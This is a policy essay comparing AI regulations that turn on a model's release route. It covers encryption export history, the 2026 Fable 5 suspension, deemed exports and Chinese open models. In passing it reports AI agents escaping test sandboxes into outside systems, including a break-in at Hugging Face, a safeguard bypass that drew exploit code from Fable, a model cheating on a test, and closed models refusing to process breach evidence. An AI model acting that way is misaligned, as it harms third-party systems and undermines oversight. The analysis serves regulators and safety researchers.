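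The gap between six and 12 is less impressive than it looks. Seven of the 14 rows come from tests that Irregular built, and the company says the other developers' cases were all the same issue. If those seven rows count as one event, the release rule's six misses become two. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects to this way of counting: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right that the incidents were separate for the companies whose systems the models entered, but seven accidents with one cause are weaker evidence about how often accidents happen than seven with different causes.

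The accidents show a weakness in release rules, however many there were. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters it puts on released models, and found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. A law that applies from release therefore takes effect when the developer adds the protections these tests lacked.

Nearly all these accidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which a regulator would also use to decide whether a model is over the capability threshold. If the duty to build a secure sandbox starts only after a model scores highly, it starts after the dangerous test. Compute or company spending is a better trigger for that duty. The threshold should be fairly low, because in the three incidents Anthropic first reported, its models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which a less capable model might manage too.

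### Why open-model cases are scarce

Most of the misuse cases above come from providers of hosted models, who can read their logs. Nobody has a log of what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 use open ones. If providers catch and publish 30 of the attackers using hosted models, and investigators identify the model in only two of the attacks using open ones, the public record has 15 hosted cases for every open one. If 500 attackers used open models and investigators identified the model at the same rate, the record would still have 30 hosted cases and only ten open ones.

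The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found out when OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. If a criminal had run an open model on private machines, no developer would have had files containing the credentials.

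Companies with complete logs also miss incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the two victims it could reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Irregular has refused to say how many incidents there were in total.

The small number of recorded cases involving open models is weak evidence that these models are safe. It is equally weak evidence of a large hidden problem, because without logs the record would look the same whether misuse was common or rare. People who want to restrict open weights and people who want to exempt them both need other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

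### Better records

Incident reports would be more useful if they always named the model and version, the release route, the safeguards that were on and the tools the model could use. Developers and hosts would need to keep activity logs long enough for investigators to request them. Summaries also need checking against the original accounts. For example, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) puts Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, in a group that "conducted unauthorized cyber activities", although it only cheated on a test.

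Reporting duties should include testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. A sensible rule would require a report as soon as a model reaches a real outside system and exempt harmful behavior that stays inside a test environment.

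Companies that host open models could keep some of the records that closed providers keep. They could store the customer's account, the times of use and a digital fingerprint of the exact model file, and release these to investigators with legal authority. This would help with cases like LAMEHUG without requiring hosts to keep every customer's conversations, but it wouldn't help with attackers who run models on their own hardware.

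Investigators can detect some uses of open models after an attack, because malware may contain a model's name or the instructions sent to it, and police may find weights on a seized computer. Published cases are mostly those that a provider saw, so the best way to estimate how common such uses are would be to examine a random sample of serious attacks. If a national cyber agency studied 200 attacks chosen at random and found no open model in any of them, it could be 95 percent confident that open models were involved in fewer than about 1.5 percent of all serious attacks. This assumes that its investigators would have recognized an open model, which the agency could test by including a few staged attacks in which it already knows which model was used.

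## Cases in which a rule turned on how a technology was released

American export law distinguished between ways of releasing software long before today's AI models. Its history shows how people got around such rules and whom the rules burdened.

### Encryption in a book and on a disk

In the early 1990s the US State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. The rules depended on both how capable the software was and how it was released. They measured capability by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a scrambled message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a short review, but not the 128-bit versions they sold at home, which had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible keys. The release condition was an exemption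 for information in the public domain, such as printed books.

Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested the exemption in 1994. He asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code (the instructions programmers write) for several strong encryption methods. The department replied that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department classed the disk as a munition. It argued that the disk held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily turn into working software. Karn sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 1996. An appeals court sent it back to the lower court in January 1997 without deciding whether the rule violated freedom of speech.

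Copying code from a page takes time and introduces mistakes, so the distinction had some logic, but the work didn't take long enough to matter. In 1997 the company behind PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann first released in 1991, printed the source code of a new version in books with more than 6,000 pages and legally exported them to Europe. About 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, then put the program online, exactly as strong as before. At $50 an hour, their work would have cost roughly $50,000, a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service.

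The export rules mostly harmed the people who obeyed them. American companies sold their foreign customers products with weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick visitors' browsers into using it.

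President Clinton transferred control of most encryption software to the Commerce Department in 1996. The department kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. From January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online after telling the government where to find it, and companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after one review. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, an appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

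The book trick wouldn't work for a large AI model. The published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. At 1,500 bytes a page, they would fill about a billion pages. But a developer doesn't need to print them, because it can legally post the file.

Critics of AI controls can fairly cite the encryption case as evidence that a rule based on the medium of release invites evasion. The case is weaker evidence that controlling a dangerous model before its first publication would fail, because the encryption rules restricted methods that textbooks already explained and foreign programmers could implement themselves. A new model may be the only one of its kind for several months.

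### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

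On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

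The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and knew that a rule about foreigners would achieve this.

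On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on its releases of these models. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and users regained access to Fable the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited two weeks of work to align Fable with American interests.

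By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. It was a much narrower remedy than a ban on foreigners, and it addressed the ability that had worried officials. It also worked against American criminals, whom the license requirement didn't cover.

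Hosted access made the order easy to enforce, since one company could comply within hours. But nationality was a poor basis for the restriction, because a provider that tried to exclude only foreigners would need identity checks good enough to detect false locations and fraudulent accounts, such as those in the alleged distillation of Claude. Without such checks, the order harmed American hospitals and software firms as much as foreign ones.

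Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could still get from other models almost everything this particular flaw would have given them, even with Fable blocked. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

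The lack of serious attacks in the weeks that followed is weak evidence that the order prevented any. If misuse of Fable would have caused one serious attack a year on average, the chance of none in any 19-day period would still be about 95 percent.

The government published no threshold that other developers could use to predict when they would get a similar letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. Other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they didn't need to. He added that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process.

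### Is hosted access an export?

The letter raised two legal questions: whether the department can control these models at all, and whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. The military-intelligence regulation names countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to every foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends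 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented.

Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a *deemed export*, even if nothing leaves the country. If a laboratory in California shows a controlled design to a French engineer, the law treats it as an export to France. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's answer should be treated like that design.

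Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably doesn't count as an export. A Fable user receives text and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that being able to access a technology isn't a release unless the access reveals the technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

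The government's best reply is that access may gradually transfer the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with the analogy that the deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The analogy is good but doesn't settle the policy question, because distillation may transfer much more of a product's value than reconstructing code does. The distillation argument would support limits on bulk querying better than a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

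Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answers are controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to build certain items, whoever or whatever produces it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers for technical information about weapons. Without jailbreaks, every model produced information in at least one category that would likely need an export license. This theory covers the dangerous answers directly, but Lutnick's letter named the models and not any kind of answer.

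No court has decided between these theories. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented the company. The government can therefore try the same argument again.

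### Why published material gets different treatment

American export rules generally exclude published information and software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on sharing it. Controls on such material would be futile and would interfere with research and free speech. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have used this exclusion because its software was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since customers could use Fable but couldn't obtain or redistribute the software. The exclusion fits open weights much better.

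The table shows how the rules would probably treat a model whose weights were on the control list:

| Release route | What a foreign person receives | Would it need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff with access to the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A partner's own copy abroad | The weights | Yes |
| API or consumer app | Answers | Disputed |
| Open weights | The weights | Probably not |

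A foreign engineer at an American lab might therefore need a license to handle a file that the lab could legally publish. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook that every library already has, but less sense for the first release of a powerful model, because that is the last moment when a control could work.

The government can make exceptions to the exclusion. For example, Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) confirms that files ready for a machine such as a 3D printer to make a gun stay under export controls even after someone posts them online. A similar exception could cover the weights of models that test above a set level of danger. It would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it would bind only people within reach of American law.

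### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the export control list, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule exempted all open weights. Developers couldn't export the controlled weights to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that in most other countries, only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards.

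The rule applied based on both a model's training compute and how it was released, much as the voluntary federal review later combined a cyber threshold with a release route. Under the rule, a company might have needed a license to put Model A, the earlier example trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, in a data center in Brazil, but it could have posted the same model online without one. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) says the rule exempted published weights because they cannot be contained after publication.

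The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights is easier to defend than the same exemption in a rule against misuse. Much of the rule aimed to keep foreign governments from stealing weights, and there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. But the exemption still let a developer avoid every security requirement by publishing its weights, although a company that sells access would lose far more revenue by doing so than it would spend on better security.

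This was never tested in practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that on May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) notes that a rule to rescind parts of it reached the White House budget office for review only in February 2026. In June, Mayer Brown still described the original rule as unenforced, not repealed. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model had passed 10^26 when Biden's officials issued the rule, so it had placed almost no burden on developers of closed models by the time the Trump administration halted enforcement.

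### Chinese open models in American companies

Many American companies now use Chinese open models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. The Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a report published on November 20, 2026, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because leading closed models had refused to process the evidence.

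The political argument intensified when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might sanction companies that did this or put them on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Moonshot had denied distillation the day before. Several researchers also doubted that Moonshot had had enough time to do it. Fable had been publicly available for about three days in June and another 15 days before Kimi K3 came out, and Moonshot must have finished most of the model's training earlier than that.

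If true, the accusation would strengthen the government's argument that hosted access can transfer technology. It would also show that closing the models to the public in June only delayed the copying.

Nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump on July 22 to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. They expected a ban to raise their costs and entrench a few large suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft and Meta, and 77 within days, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to address unlawful distillation through targeted rules.

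The signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run their own copies of open models, and Meta publishes models. Their argument about cost is still reasonable, since a startup that lost access to a cheap model would have to pay more or rebuild its product. Their claim that openness helps defenders is harder to judge from Hugging Face's example alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who didn't sign, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open models. He called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter chip controls, and action against large-scale distillation.

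Officials had not restricted the use of open models by the end of July. In November the House chairs were still only recommending limits, which would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also proposed building up American alternatives, and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

### What governments can still control after publication

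In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, if officials choose the right chokepoints. Kimi K3 is a useful example because Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

**Sanctions and the Entity List affect different transactions.** Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would mainly restrict what Americans send to it, such as chips. An American company could still download Kimi K3. Sanctions could also forbid dealings with Moonshot. That would matter to large hosts, because the model's license requires high-revenue companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before they resell access to the model. A small company that runs its own copy doesn't need that agreement, although its lawyers might advise against using a sanctioned firm's model.

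**Hosts and cloud companies can cut off many ordinary users.** Just loading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill the memory of about 20 H100 chips, so most users will depend on a host or rented machines. If the government ordered American hosts to remove the model, the typical customer would switch to another model, but a criminal could try a foreign host or a smaller model.

**Procurement rules are easier to enforce.** A federal agency can refuse to buy software that contains a Chinese model and can require contractors to declare which models they use. A contractor could hide a model's origin by renaming and fine-tuning it, but would risk losing its contracts and perhaps facing a fraud case. These rules are a sensible response to fears that a foreign model contains hidden flaws or that a power company might come to depend on one. They don't prevent attackers from misusing a model, because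 they apply only to agencies and their contractors.

The government can also try to slow the next model by limiting access to chips. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced American chips, to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*). The rule was public and applied to a whole industry, whereas in Anthropic's case officials had used a private letter.

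### Models withheld from the European Union

Some developers have responded to European law by excluding the European Union from their model releases. In July 2024, Meta said it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its license for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, published that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Tencent's licenses for several Hunyuan models also exclude the EU.

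A license doesn't stop anyone from copying a file. A careful company in Munich will obey it and lose access to the model, but an anonymous attacker in the same city can download the weights from a copy posted elsewhere. Meta's license also let Europeans use finished products that contained the model, so the exclusion mainly affected European developers. This is a bad outcome if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the law can no longer constrain the model's developer, while the danger to Europeans stays about the same.

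Whether the AI Act caused these decisions is less clear. Meta's main complaint in 2024 was about how European data protection law applied to training on people's posts, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. A developer might therefore have withheld the same models even if the Act had used a different trigger for its duties.

The other cases have similar complications. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it restricted Fable, and Kimi K3 is Chinese as well as open. A fair comparison of triggers would need similar models from similar companies under different rules, and no country has produced one. Cases also become famous because something went wrong. People hear about volunteers who scanned 6,000 pages to defeat an export rule, but not about a foreign company that went without strong encryption in 1994 because it was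 too much trouble to get.
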